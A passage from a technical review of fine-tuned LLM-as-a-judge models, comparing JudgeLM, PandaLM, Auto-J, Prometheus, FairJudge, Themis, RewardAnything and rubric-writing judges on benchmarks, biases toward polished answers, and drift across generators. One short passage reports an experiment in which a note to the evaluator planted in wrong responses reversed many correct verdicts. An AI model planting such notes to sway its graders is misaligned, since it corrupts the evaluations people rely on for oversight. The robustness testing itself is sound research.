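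| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7 billion) | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.38 | 48.7 |
| PandaLM (7 billion) | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.39 | 55.2 |
| Auto-J (13 billion) | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.59 | 51.7 |
| Prometheus (13 billion), comparing | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | – | 53.2 |
| Prometheus, grading each response | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | 0.87 | – |
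| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.56 | – |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 | 66.9 |

The judges did well on their own test sets. JudgeLM came within two points of GPT-4, and Prometheus had a much higher correlation than GPT-4. But Prometheus had an unusual advantage. GPT-4 had written each test response to fit a particular score, and that score counted as the correct answer. Prometheus had trained on 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had written in the same way, 20,000 for each score from 1 to 5, so it could learn how GPT-4 writes for a particular score. A model that scored the responses purely on their merits would not have had this information.

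Prometheus scored 24.6% on JudgeLM's test when it had to compare two responses, which is worse than guessing at random between the three outcomes (first, second or tie). Its score rose to 54.2% when Huang and colleagues had it grade each response separately and then compared the grades. Much of its poor result on direct comparison therefore came from the format of the task.

Even 54.2% may underestimate how well Prometheus could distinguish responses. It has only five possible scores, so two responses often get the same one, which counts as an error unless the correct verdict is a tie. Ties make up about 11% of PandaLM's test set but 27% of Auto-J's. When it graded responses separately, Prometheus did slightly better on Auto-J's set than on PandaLM's, while every other judge did far worse on Auto-J's.

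JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained only to compare responses, also did poorly at scoring single ones. Their correlations with the target scores were below 0.4. Auto-J, which was trained on both tasks, reached 0.59, although only 960 of its original training examples were single responses.

The three judges trained on pairs did much better on each other's pairs. Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test set, and JudgeLM was less than a point behind. Changing the task hurt these judges far more than changing the dataset. But the datasets were similar, with general instructions and responses mostly from models of the same period, so these results don't show how the judges would handle newer generators.

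On MT-Bench, the four judges scored between 49% and 55%, well below GPT-4's 67%. None had been trained on conversations with several turns, and Li and colleagues had kept only the first turn of each conversation. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to this lack of multi-turn training, but they report no results for the first turns alone, so the questions may instead have been harder.

Percentages from different papers are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues reported 59.3% for PandaLM on its own test set, ten points below the figure in the table. They ran every pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, which probably explains much of the difference.

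### Wrong answers that look better

LLMBar, a test set from 2023, checks whether a judge is misled by good presentation. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction, and the other doesn't but looks better, for example because it is more fluent or detailed. If a user asks for a one-sentence summary, the correct response might be a plain sentence and the wrong one an elegant page of analysis. LLMBar also contains a set of ordinary pairs, called Natural. The table shows accuracy in percent.

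| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM (7 billion) | 62.0 | 23.1 | 26.1 | 46.8 | 28.3 |
| PandaLM (7 billion) | 59.0 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 42.6 | 26.1 |
| Auto-J (13 billion) | 70.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 | 46.8 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus (7 billion) | 53.0 | 22.4 | 17.4 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |

All four judges scored below 50% on every adversarial set. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the judges were probably using presentation as a sign of quality. Some of the errors may have been ties, which always count as wrong on LLMBar, and Prometheus had trouble with comparisons in general. But ties can't easily explain why Auto-J fell from 70% on ordinary pairs to 21% on one of the adversarial sets.

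This failure matters because developers often train chatbots to write fluently. A judge with this bias could rate a new chatbot higher for writing more elegantly, even if it follows instructions less well.

### Judging a single criterion

Users sometimes want to check only one thing, such as whether a response is factually correct. Huang and colleagues tested the judge models on this kind of check with three factuality datasets from HaluEval (question answering, summaries and dialogue), one toxicity dataset and one safety dataset.

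On the factuality datasets, GPT-4 was right in 72% to 85% of cases, Auto-J in 53% to 63%, and Prometheus in only 45% to 51%, even though Kim and colleagues had designed Prometheus to follow detailed criteria. On safety, GPT-4 chose the correct response 98.8% of the time, Auto-J 86.9%, JudgeLM 82.5% and PandaLM 57.0%.

Huang and colleagues also gave Auto-J and Prometheus their original prompts, which did not mention the specific criterion. Both judges often did about as well as with the adapted prompts, or slightly better. On toxicity, for example, Prometheus scored 81.2% with its original prompt and 77.1% with the adapted one. Huang and colleagues concluded that both judges had lost the general ability to understand instructions.

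Auto-J is an exception in their own results. On the safety dataset, it scored 71.8% with its original prompt and 86.9% with the prompt about safety. Its training on 58 kinds of request may have made it more responsive to instructions than the other judges.

### Changing the prompt

General models often give better answers if the prompt asks them to reason first or includes a few worked examples. Huang and colleagues tried both methods. When told to reason before giving a verdict, JudgeLM and PandaLM instead kept to the output format from their training, and their accuracy fell by about a point or less.

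Worked examples made almost no difference to PandaLM but lowered JudgeLM's accuracy from 82.4% to 68.6% on its own test set and from 68.2% to 41.1% on PandaLM's. Huang and colleagues contrast this with large improvements in OpenAI's models. Reasoning before judging did improve GPT-3.5's accuracy, by 2.7 and 5.6 points on the two test sets, and GPT-4's by 1.3 points. But worked examples lowered GPT-4's accuracy on PandaLM's test set from 75.8% to 64.9%, so they could also harm models that weren't fine-tuned as judges. The fine-tuned judges' failure to reason when asked is stronger evidence that training had made them inflexible.

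Huang and colleagues then retrained JudgeLM with the explanation placed before the scores. Accuracy on the safety dataset fell from 85.6% to 75.2%, and to 72.4% when o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, wrote the explanations. The explanations came from a model that already had the scores, so they may have justified a verdict rather than helped to reach one.

PandaLM's developers had found the opposite. Accuracy dropped from 59.3% to 47.3% when they trained PandaLM on verdicts alone, without explanations or reference answers. However, the second response was the better one in 472 of the 999 test pairs, so a judge that always picked it would have had about the same accuracy if each pair was shown in only one order. The version without explanations had an F1 of 0.32, close to that judge's 0.30. It may have learned to give the same answer almost every time, in which case the drop came from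 a failed training run and isn't evidence that explanations help.

### Are these judges just classifiers?

Huang and colleagues argue that all these failures occurred because fine-tuning on one task with a fixed prompt turned a general language model into a classifier for that task. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels and doesn't need to be able to write or follow instructions.

To test this, they trained three models on each judge's training data. The first was an ordinary fine-tuned judge based on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, which generated its verdict as text. The second replaced Vicuna's text output with a linear layer that returned only a label or score. The third did the same with DeBERTa, a model related to BERT and about 20 times smaller than Vicuna. The table uses the same measures as before.

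| Model | JudgeLM data | PandaLM data | Auto-J data | Prometheus data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 82.4 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna, generating text | 82.4 | 72.4 | 47.6 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna, as a classifier | 82.2 | 70.9 | 46.8 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, as a classifier | 81.3 | 72.3 | 31.7 | 0.81 |

DeBERTa nearly matched the much larger text generators on three of the four datasets. Huang and colleagues suggest that it failed on Auto-J's data because many of the test examples exceeded its 512-token limit. On PandaLM's data, its accuracy was close to that of the generators, but its F1 was only 51.8, compared with 60.8 for the Vicuna judge, possibly because it was worse at recognising ties.

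The three new models also tended to make the same errors. On Prometheus's test set, each model's scores had a correlation of roughly 0.8 with the target scores. If their errors had been independent, the models' scores would have had correlations of about 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) with each other, but the correlations were between 0.95 and 0.98. Their correlations with GPT-4's scores were only about 0.63, close to what independent errors would produce. The models had evidently learned something specific to their shared training data that GPT-4 did not use.

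These results support a narrow version of the argument, that the judges' test sets did not require the abilities of a large language model, so a high score on them was little evidence of those abilities. But the experiment mostly compared the models on familiar data, and it can't show that being a classifier caused the failures on other data.

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) include one comparison on unfamiliar data in an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. They report that a DeBERTa classifier scored between 27% and 55% on LLMBar's adversarial sets, which was poor but better than all four released judges on every set. They suggest that models trained to produce fluent, wordy text may also favor it when judging. If so, some of the bias comes from the base models rather than from turning them into classifiers.

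The study also lacks results for the base models before fine-tuning. A judge with 7 or 13 billion parameters may do badly on factual questions simply because it stores less factual knowledge than GPT-4. Other evidence suggests that the base models were already poor judges. Zhu and colleagues found that a Vicuna model with 13 billion parameters, not trained as a judge, failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of questions. On Auto-J's test, Li and colleagues reported scores of 29.0% for the base model and 54.8% for Auto-J. Fine-tuning clearly made the models better at their own task, and the best evidence that it made them worse at anything is their inability to change format on request.

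Huang and colleagues also did not test the largest judges. In its developers' evaluation, the 33-billion-parameter version of JudgeLM agreed with people on 75.2% of PandaLM's test pairs, ten percentage points more than the 7-billion version.

The strongest evidence against blaming classification itself comes from *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), which tested 14 "decision models". These models answer yes-or-no, multiple-choice or rating questions about a text by returning probabilities in one pass, without generating any text. On LLMBar, the best scored 88.5%, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning (87.8%) and close to Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning (91.4%). A model can therefore work like a classifier and still recognize that a polished answer is wrong. The decision models accept many kinds of question, and their rankings on general leaderboards that include no judging tasks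 closely predicted how well they judged. This suggests that the narrow training of the 2023 judges was a bigger problem than their fixed outputs.

Judging in a single pass works less well on questions that require reasoning. On JudgeBench, where judges have to find the factually or logically correct answer, the best decision model scored 84.6% and Opus 94.7%. Subramanian also compared a decision model and a general model, each with 4 billion parameters. The decision model scored 68.3% on JudgeBench using a checklist, while the general model scored 84.0% when it could reason first. Giving the decision models a reference answer written by GPT-5.6 closed most of the gap, and 11 of the 14 then scored between 90% and 93%.

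### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

The 2024 version of Huang's study proposes a way to keep using fine-tuned judges despite their weaknesses. The judge evaluates every case, and a general model re-evaluates those where the judge is least certain. To measure uncertainty, Huang and colleagues use the entropy of the judge's word choices. At each step, the judge assigns a probability $p_\theta$ to every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The average entropy over a verdict of $T$ tokens is

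$$H_\theta = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. Some texts are hard for any model to predict, so they also subtract the entropy of the judge's base model:

$$H_{\text{calibrated}} = H_{\text{judge}} - H_{\text{base}}$$

They sent GPT-4 the half of the cases with the least confident verdicts. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts for JudgeLM. The fourth column is the midpoint between JudgeLM and GPT-4, which is roughly the accuracy that sending GPT-4 a random half would give.

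| Test set | JudgeLM alone | GPT-4 alone | Random half to GPT-4 | Least confident half to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 82.8 | 98.8 | 90.8 | 96.4 |
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| PandaLM | 68.2 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| Auto-J | 45.3 | 56.9 | 51.1 | 54.1 |

Choosing cases by confidence closed most of the gap to GPT-4 with half as many GPT-4 calls. The subtraction added little. When Huang and colleagues looked only at the half of the cases where JudgeLM was most confident, the verdicts selected by plain entropy were slightly more accurate than those selected with the subtraction on some test sets and slightly less accurate on others.

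They did not test the method on LLMBar, multi-turn conversations or single-response scoring, where the judges had done worst. A judge that systematically scores polished answers higher may be very confident when it is wrong, and those cases would then never be sent to GPT-4. In the 2025 version of the study, they left the method out and said they offered no solution.

With better judges, the same idea works well on LLMBar. Subramanian had two of the stronger decision models, Jev and pplx-decider, judge every pair and sent uncertain cases to Opus. Sending 17% of the pairs was enough to match Opus's accuracy of 91.7%. On JudgeBench, accuracy was still two points below Opus's when 60% of the pairs went to Opus.

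Confidence may not protect against deliberate manipulation, though. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong response of each pair. The note reversed 23% of Jev's correct verdicts and 49% of another decision model's, but none of a third's.

### FairJudge

The scores of the 2023 judges are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced the judges, their base models and the version of GPT-4 they were compared with. But newer fine-tuned judges still use some of the same data. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) built their training set from JudgeLM's records and tried to correct several of the older judges' faults.

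FairJudge is based on Qwen3-VL, an open model that also accepts images, in versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It first learned to judge with explicit rubrics, then learned through DPO from pairs of judgments in which the worse one was biased by something irrelevant, such as the order, length or formatting of the answers. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it when its scores for separate answers agreed with its comparisons of them.

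Yang and colleagues also tested the base model, so readers can see what the training added. The table shows agreement with the labels in percent.

| Judge | PandaLM test | JudgeLM test | FairJudge test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8 billion), before training | 69.6 | 73.8 | 66.4 | 82.1 |
| FairJudge (8 billion) | 76.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 84.8 |
| JudgeLM (7 billion) | 66.8 | 78.0 | 69.6 | 46.6 |
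| PandaLM (7 billion) | 65.8 | 67.4 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion) | 64.8 | 72.0 | 56.0 | 83.3 |

RewardBench is the furthest of these test sets from the training data. JudgeLM and PandaLM did very badly on it, which supports Huang's findings with a test that neither judge's developers had designed. FairJudge beat its base model by only 2.7 points on RewardBench, compared with 5 to 7 points on the other three sets. The smaller gain is partly to be expected, since the base model already scored 82%. On a benchmark of questions about images, FairJudge's training added 2.3 points on average.

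The other three test sets are more like FairJudge's training data. FairJudge's own test set came from the same process as that data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the JudgeLM test set comes from the same source as the records they started from. PandaLM's test set has human labels and different questions, but like JudgeLM's data, it consists of general instructions answered by open models from 2023.

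FairJudge was trained on both scoring and comparison, so switching between them no longer tests it on an unfamiliar task. Yang and colleagues report no separate results for multi-turn conversations, adversarial pairs like LLMBar's, or single criteria such as factuality. Even on the two tasks it was trained on, its separate scores agreed with its direct comparisons in only 65.5% of cases, compared with 60.6% for the base model.

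## Judges that take the criteria as input

A judge that takes the criteria as input computes a score $s_\theta(x,y,c)$ from the input $x$, the response $y$ and a written criterion $c$. It is trained on many criteria so that it learns to apply whichever one it receives. The original Prometheus received a rubric with every response, yet it did little better than guessing when Huang and colleagues used it to check facts. Other developers kept the idea because it could let users adapt a judge to new requirements by rewriting $c$, without retraining the weights $\theta$.

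A judge that takes the criteria as input has to be accurate on criteria that were missing from its training data. Its verdict also has to change when only the criterion changes, and a judge can do badly at this even if it is accurate on new criteria.

### The same two answers under two criteria

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to reset a router. Answer A is "Hold the reset button for ten seconds." Answer B gives the same instruction, adds that a reset erases the network name and password, and explains how to set them up again. A judge should prefer A if the criterion is brevity and B if it is completeness.

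A judge that ignores its rubric and prefers longer answers picks B both times. On a test of such reversed pairs, it scores 50%. But if a test's criteria mostly favour the answer people would prefer anyway, the same judge might score 90%, and nobody would notice that it ignored the rubric.

A judge may also give the criterion too little weight. Suppose the gap between its two scores is a general preference $g$ plus an effect $e_c$ of the criterion:

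$$s_\theta(x,A,c) - s_\theta(x,B,c) = g + e_c$$

Let $g$ be −2, a strong preference for B, and let $e_c$ be +1 for brevity and −1 for completeness. The gap is then −1 under brevity and −3 under completeness. In the Bradley-Terry model, A has a 27% chance of winning under brevity and a 5% chance under completeness. The rubric changes the scores, but B remains the likely winner under both criteria.

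### Training on many criteria

Hu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Themis*, built a judge with 8 billion parameters from existing human ratings. They collected 58 datasets with about half a million samples, covering nine tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Many of the datasets named an aspect of quality without defining it, so Hu and colleagues wrote the missing definitions. They also had GPT-4 evaluate every sample ten times, writing an analysis before each rating.

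They then cut the data to about 67,000 training examples, spread across combinations of task, aspect and rating. They preferred samples where GPT-4's ten ratings mostly agreed and the most frequent one was close to the human rating. GPT-4 also checked whether each analysis fitted its rating and discussed the right aspect.

After supervised fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues used a modified form of DPO. The winning evaluation $o^+$ gave GPT-4's most frequent rating for a text, and the losing one $o^-$ gave a different rating. If $\Delta$ is the difference inside the standard DPO loss, theirs is

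$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\Delta - \alpha\,|R(o^+)-R(o^-)|\right)$$

where $R$ is the rating in each evaluation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. An evaluation that is three points off has to lose by more than one that is a single point off.

Filtering the training data helped more than adding to it. On six test datasets, training on 67,000 unfiltered samples gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.476 with human ratings, and training on the full half million gave 0.493. Training on the filtered set gave 0.508 before DPO and 0.542 after. GPT-4 scored 0.521.

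Hu and colleagues also tested Themis on two tasks missing from its training data, long-form question answering and instruction following. Its average correlation over ten aspects was 0.545, against 0.442 for GPT-4 and 0.317 for Auto-J. About four fifths of its lead over GPT-4 came from two aspects, logical coherence and overall usefulness. On completeness, Themis scored 0.381, below both GPT-4 at 0.653 and COMETKiwi, a translation metric that takes no criteria, at 0.464. The tasks were new to Themis, but aspects like relevance and factual accuracy are common in ratings of summaries and dialogue, so this was an easier test of how it handles new criteria.

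*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) used artificial data with far more criteria. It started from the first Prometheus's training data, which covers 1,000 criteria and has five responses to each instruction, one for each score. Kim and colleagues formed all ten possible pairs of responses for each of the 20,000 instructions, which gave 200,000 comparisons, and had GPT-4 explain how the two responses in each pair differed.

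They trained one model on the scores and another on the comparisons, then merged the weights. The simplest way is a weighted average:

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{compare}}$$

A variant of this merging method worked best. In the larger version, based on Mixtral-8x7B, the merged model's scores had an average correlation of 0.670 with GPT-4's. A single model trained on both kinds of data reached 0.595, lower than the 0.625 for a model trained only on scores.

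On their own test set of comparisons, with 200 criteria, the larger model was right 90.7% of the time and GPT-4 85.5%. On three test sets that other researchers built with human labels, GPT-4 was ahead by 3 to 8 points. On the FLASK benchmark, the larger model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.555, up from 0.449 for the original Prometheus but below GPT-4's 0.679.

In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used separate criteria for training and testing. They wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, then used 150 for training and the other 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. For each training example, several language models answered the same prompt, and four large models scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm then looked for the longest ranking that most of the four supported. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000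 pairs.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on these lists with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several evaluations of the same list, each evaluation receives a reward, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Accuracy made up 85% of the reward and format the other 15%. The accuracy part penalized swapping two answers of very different quality more than swapping two similar ones. The table shows the share of RABench pairs in the right order.

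| Judge | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3 |
| RewardAnything | 81.9 |
| RewardAnything, without reasoning before the verdict | 73.9 |
| Same data, supervised fine-tuning instead of GRPO | 62.3 |
| Trained and tested without principles | 67.4 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 82.5 |

RewardAnything gained more than ten points on principles it had never seen. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data made the model worse than before training, which Yu and colleagues attribute to memorisation. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher than RewardAnything, but it was one of the four models that produced the labels.

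The judge that was given no principle still got 67.4% of the pairs right. All the models that wrote the test answers were instructed to follow the principle, so the stronger models probably wrote better answers regardless of which principle was used. RABench is therefore good evidence that RewardAnything is accurate on new criteria, but weaker evidence that its verdicts depend on those criteria.

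### Changing only the criterion

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset for this second question. Each prompt comes with two answers and two criteria, and the better answer under one criterion is the worse one under the other. In one example, the prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer is better if the criterion is nutritional and historical fact, and the other if it is economic impact. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and people agreed with 97% of the labels in a sample of 100.

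The table shows accuracy, in percent, on these reversed pairs and on Preference Bench, the test set of comparisons that Kim and colleagues made for Prometheus 2.

| Judge | Reversed pairs, no criterion | Reversed pairs, with criterion | Preference Bench, no criterion | Preference Bench, with criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 (7 billion) | 50.3 | 79.9 | 95.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8 billion) | 49.4 | 85.0 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
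| Mistral reward model (7 billion) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Same model, trained on reversed pairs | 51.1 | 98.5 | 91.3 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

Prometheus 2 scored 95% on its own test set without seeing the criterion, so its high score there is not evidence that it uses the rubric. On the reversed pairs it did use the criterion, but less reliably than Llama 3 Instruct, a general-purpose model of similar size. At 80% accuracy, it would get both criteria right for between 60% and 80% of the pairs, depending on how its errors are distributed.

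In a blunter test, Pitis and colleagues told the judges that they were looking for bad examples and that poor answers should get higher ratings. On Preference Bench, Prometheus 2 still chose the good answer in 71.1% of cases, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Training on reversed pairs largely fixed the problem, at least for pairs from the same source. It also raised the Mistral model's accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7% on a test set from other researchers, where the preferred answer also depends on the context. A judge trained on ordinary preference data doesn't have to learn to use the criterion, because it can often predict the preferred answer without it.

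People, too, often prefer different answers on different criteria. For *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) had people compare answers to questions about images, one criterion at a time, and deliberately kept many pairs where the winner depended on the criterion. The best models were right on every criterion for only 32.8% of the open-ended prompts and 53.2% of the reasoning problems. Judges fine-tuned on overall preferences became better at checking answers against the image, but the improvement did not carry over to the other criteria.

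General models can also fail badly at applying the criteria they are given. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for answers to medical questions and kept the answers the same. Their prompted judge, Qwen2.5-7B, reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Another language model had written the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. But the judge also reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases when the answer changed and the criterion stayed the same, so it seems to be a weak judge in general, not just weak at following rubrics.

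### Writing the rubric before judging

Users often have no rubric for a particular question. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, trained one model to write a rubric for each pair of responses and another to judge the pair by it. Both are based on Qwen3-8B, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, produced the training data in three steps:

1. It analysed each response on the dimensions that mattered for the instruction, and quoted the passages that supported each point.
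2. It wrote a short rubric that explained why people had preferred one response to the other.
3. It judged the pair again using only this rubric, and Liu and colleagues discarded the rubric if the verdict was wrong.

The rubric writer trained on 3,000 of these examples. The judge trained on another 3,000, in which the large model justified a verdict using the smaller model's rubric. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks of general preferences.

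| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 76.4 |
| Rubrics from a writer trained without step 1 | 79.0 |
| CDRRM rubrics, untrained judge | 85.8 |
| CDRRM rubrics, trained judge | 87.0 |

Most of the gain came from the rubrics, and the rubric writer needed very little training data. With an untrained judge, average accuracy was 85.6% after the writer had trained on 1,000 examples and 86.0% after 12,000. The judge improved between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, with little further gain up to 20,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that writing rubrics is easy to learn. Another possible explanation is that Qwen3-8B could already write rubrics and only had to learn which kind worked.

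One example in the CDRRM paper resembles the router question. A user asks for an executive summary of a company's website. One response is a complete paragraph, and the other is a long, formatted report that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, Qwen3-8B chose the report and praised its detail. CDRRM chose the paragraph after generating two rules: the summary must be complete, and it must not contain headings or bullet points that nobody asked for.

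CDRRM infers these criteria from the instruction and the responses, so it has no information about preferences the user hasn't expressed. For the router question, it could not determine whether the user wanted a brief answer or a complete one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that rubrics written by models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length. They often miss unstated requirements such as safety, and more computation during judging does not fix this.

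A model that sees both responses while writing a rubric may also write one that justifies a preference it already has. To avoid this in its training data, *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had a large model first list the differences between two responses and mark which ones mattered. The model then wrote the rubric from this list alone. The resulting judge, also based on Qwen3-8B, scored 76.1% on RM-Bench, where CDRRM scored 85.8%. The more careful procedure has therefore not produced a more accurate judge, although the two systems used different training data. But RM-Bench checks only the verdict, so a judge gets credit for a correct verdict even if it invents the reason.

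### Ambiguous rubrics

A rubric for the router question might include both brevity and completeness without saying which matters more. Either answer could then win, depending on how the judge weighs the two. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) calls this unstated weighting "silent value completion" and points out that such a judge can agree with people even though the rubric doesn't determine the winner. Retraining the judge may change the weighting even if the rubric stays the same. Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities generally worked better.

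Details that should make no difference can also affect the scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels while keeping their descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the converted scores never agreed with the originals more closely than scores from a repeated run did, and they often agreed less. According to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a judge's verdict on one item can depend on which other items it evaluates at the same time.

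### Criteria that change during grading

People often don't know all their criteria before they start grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use a tool that suggests criteria and builds automatic checks from them. The professionals were evaluating how well a language model extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of errors, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

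Two participants, for example, began with the rule that every extracted item must be a proper noun. After seeing more results, they wanted to accept a list if most of its items were proper nouns. Others went back and changed earlier grades. One participant twice marked a result as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, so those labels did not match the participant's opinion.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. They doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting the criteria to the results they saw. A new generator with different errors could therefore lead people to change their criteria again. If so, quality drift and changes in criteria are partly the same problem.

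Later studies found similar revisions but differ on whether they are improvements. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared criteria that experts and lay users wrote before and after reading a model's output. Some themes became less common afterwards, possibly because the examples had narrowed people's attention. The paper asks whether such changes are real revisions or a kind of overfitting to the examples. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant who was scoring cases by blood loss added age as a criterion after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. That is a real improvement, since this fact holds whatever examples the participant had seen.

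Judges that take a rubric as input are easier to update than judges with built-in criteria. A user can edit the rubric and score the older texts again, whereas changing built-in criteria requires new labels and retraining. Some developers rewrite the rubric while a generator is training.

### What a rubric cannot supply

A rubric can require that a drug dose be correct, but a judge that hasn't learned the right dose cannot check it. The user could write the dose into the rubric, but would have to do so for every question.

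Themis's performance depends heavily on the model it is built on. Using the same method, Hu and colleagues got an average correlation of 0.478 with Llama 2 7B, 0.500 with Llama 2 13B and 0.542 with Llama 3 8B. The Llama 3 version still did worse than GPT-4 on dialogue and translation. Hu and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 is much better at dialogue and at other languages, a gap they consider almost impossible to close with their limited training.

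A judge may also be limited to certain kinds of verdict. Kim and colleagues warn that Prometheus 2 can only give scores from 1 to 5 or choose between two responses. Rewriting the rubric will not make it give a score out of ten, complete a checklist or rank five responses.

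## Judges trained on older models and tested on newer ones

A judge can apply the right criterion and still become less accurate when the generators change. Sellam and colleagues simulated such a change for BLEURT by resampling old translations, all from the same set of systems. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used real differences between generators, training judges on weaker language models' answers and testing them on stronger models' answers to the same kinds of question.

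### Separating questions from responses

Singh and colleagues treat the question that a judge receives as a sample from a distribution $\mathcal{Q}$, and each of the two answers as a sample from a distribution $\mathcal{R}$. The judge's input then comes from

$$\mathcal{X} = \mathcal{Q}\times\mathcal{R}\times\mathcal{R}$$

Training and use each have their own version:

$$\mathcal{X}^{\text{train}} = \mathcal{Q}^{\text{train}}\times\mathcal{R}^{\text{train}}\times\mathcal{R}^{\text{train}}, \qquad \mathcal{X}^{\text{test}} = \mathcal{Q}^{\text{test}}\times\mathcal{R}^{\text{test}}\times\mathcal{R}^{\text{test}}$$

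The question distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ covers subject and difficulty, and the response distribution $\mathcal{R}$ covers style, ability and the quirks of particular model families. Treating the two as a product is a simplification, since an answer depends on its question, but it lets an experimenter change one and hold the other fixed. If a new chatbot answers last year's exam, only $\mathcal{R}$ has changed, which is quality drift. Domain shift is mainly a change in $\mathcal{Q}$, as when last year's chatbot answers a new exam in another subject.

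### The experiment

The questions came from two datasets with known answers. DeepScaleR contains 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro contains 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Nine open language models answered each question 20 times. Four of them, which Singh and colleagues called weak, were right in 17% to 26% of their attempts on the mathematics problems and 35% to 43% on MMLU-Pro. The other five, which they called strong, were right in 42% to 50% of their attempts on the mathematics problems and 56% to 69% on MMLU-Pro.

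Each pair given to the judge contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. If Qwen2-7B, one of the weak models, solved a problem in 5 of its 20 attempts, a pair could combine one of the 5 right answers with one of the 15 wrong ones. A judge therefore couldn't succeed by learning which model usually does better and recognising its style.

A model that was right in all 20 attempts at a problem, or wrong in all 20, supplied no pair for that problem. Weak models mostly had no pairs for hard problems, and strong models had none for easy ones. Singh and colleagues removed any problem that appeared in only one of the two sets of pairs, so that both sets covered the same problems.

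The researchers built judges from three base models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. No judge evaluated answers written by its own base model. GPT-4o, the teacher, wrote several judgements of each training pair, and the researchers kept the pairs that it judged correctly at least once and incorrectly at least once. They trained each base model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with DPO, and with a loss that weighted the two equally. For each combination of base model and training method, they trained one judge on answers from weak models (the old judge) and one on answers from strong models (the new judge).

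All the results use consistent accuracy, on which random guessing scores 25%. Each test set had about 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about one percentage point.

### Five measures

The table shows the accuracies, in percent, of the two judges that Singh and colleagues built from Ministral-8B with the combined loss. The last two columns use questions from the training data, but with new answers.

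| Judge | Weak answers, new questions | Strong answers, new questions | Weak answers, training questions | Strong answers, training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (trained on weak answers) | 56.72 | 53.26 | 61.39 | 56.41 |
| New (trained on strong answers) | 58.82 | 60.86 | 62.25 | 67.30 |

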